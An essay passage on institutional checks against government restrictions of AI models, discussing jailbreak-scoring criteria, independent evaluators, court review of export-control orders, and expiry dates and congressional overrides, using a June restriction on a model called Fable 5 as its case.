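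Anthropic has proposed criteria for scoring jailbreaks and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria are how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's own evidence, the jailbreak that led to the June order would score very low on the first criterion. If a scale like this had been in force, Commerce would have had to explain why a jailbreak with a low score justified a worldwide restriction.

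AI companies are writing the scale that rates their own products' failures. David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects that AI companies should not be setting their own limits. His objection has some force here, because a company benefits from a scale that makes its products' failures look minor. Anthropic's history of loosening its own thresholds also supports his objection, though some of those changes had good reasons. Anthropic itself says the rules should become law and apply equally to all frontier developers. Companies could still contribute what they know about jailbreaks, as drug makers do about side effects, while a legislature or an agency decides how much risk is acceptable.

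### Independent evaluators

The June events show that testers' independence from companies isn't enough. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had ordered the restriction. Even if CAISI's staff were objective, an outsider would have had difficulty telling whether their findings or the negotiations with Anthropic ended the order.

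An evaluator independent of both sides could make a restriction harder to impose on a pretext and harder to keep without evidence. Suppose the law had required such an evaluator to compare Fable 5 with other available models within five days. If Anthropic's results are correct, the comparison would have undermined the case for the order in its first week. The evaluator could also have told the public if Anthropic was wrong. The twice-yearly audits in the Great American AI Act would give evaluators regular access, but they would be too infrequent for a dispute that lasted 18 days.

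Evaluators can keep officials and companies from relying on bad factual arguments, which would have been useful in June, but they can't settle how much danger is too much.

### Court review

A court can enforce a limit that officials would rather ignore, if someone sues in time. The June order was open to challenge. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review points out that someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and that the government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

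The government's best reply is that a rival could use the model's answers to train a similar model, so access would gradually give away the technology. But the rules expressly allow companies to share the runnable version of a program with foreign nationals in the United States, even though programmers can, with effort, work out the source code from it. Harvard Law Review concludes that the order's legal basis was novel and uncertain.

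A legal technology company sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, and courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer affects anyone. According to S&P Global (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. Without a ruling against that position, the department could send another letter like it.

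Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. OpenAI received a request, so there was no order for a judge to strike down, and the June executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, sees this approach as an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial accountability. Courts can sometimes examine whether a request is coercive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers "advice" about objectionable books, backed by the threat of prosecution. But a company has to be willing to sue, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next launch will often choose to wait two weeks instead.

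### Expiry dates and overrides

An expiry date can end a restriction without anyone having to challenge it in court, because its supporters must win another vote to keep it. Congress gave the 1994 assault weapons ban a ten-year limit and let it lapse in 2004, so the ban did not lead to the confiscation Krauthammer had hoped for, at least in federal law.

Other expiry dates have restrained governments much less. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress set sixteen of the new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until 2020. Legislators who let such a power lapse risk blame for the next attack, and many would fear similar blame if they let a restriction on AI lapse. Even a restriction that does expire can make later ones easier to impose. A government that has built laboratories and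 registered every large computing cluster will still have the laboratories and the list when the law lapses.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress should be able to override a president's restriction on a model. This check is probably much weaker than it sounds. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a measure that the president can veto, and a president who imposed the restriction would probably veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

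Opponents may need two-thirds of both chambers to override a restriction, but if it has an expiry date, they need only enough votes in one chamber to stop its renewal. For example, a law could let the government block a model immediately for 30 days and require an act of Congress for anything longer. Such a law would have allowed the entire June order, which lasted 18 days, but a private letter alone could not have kept the next order in place until the autumn.
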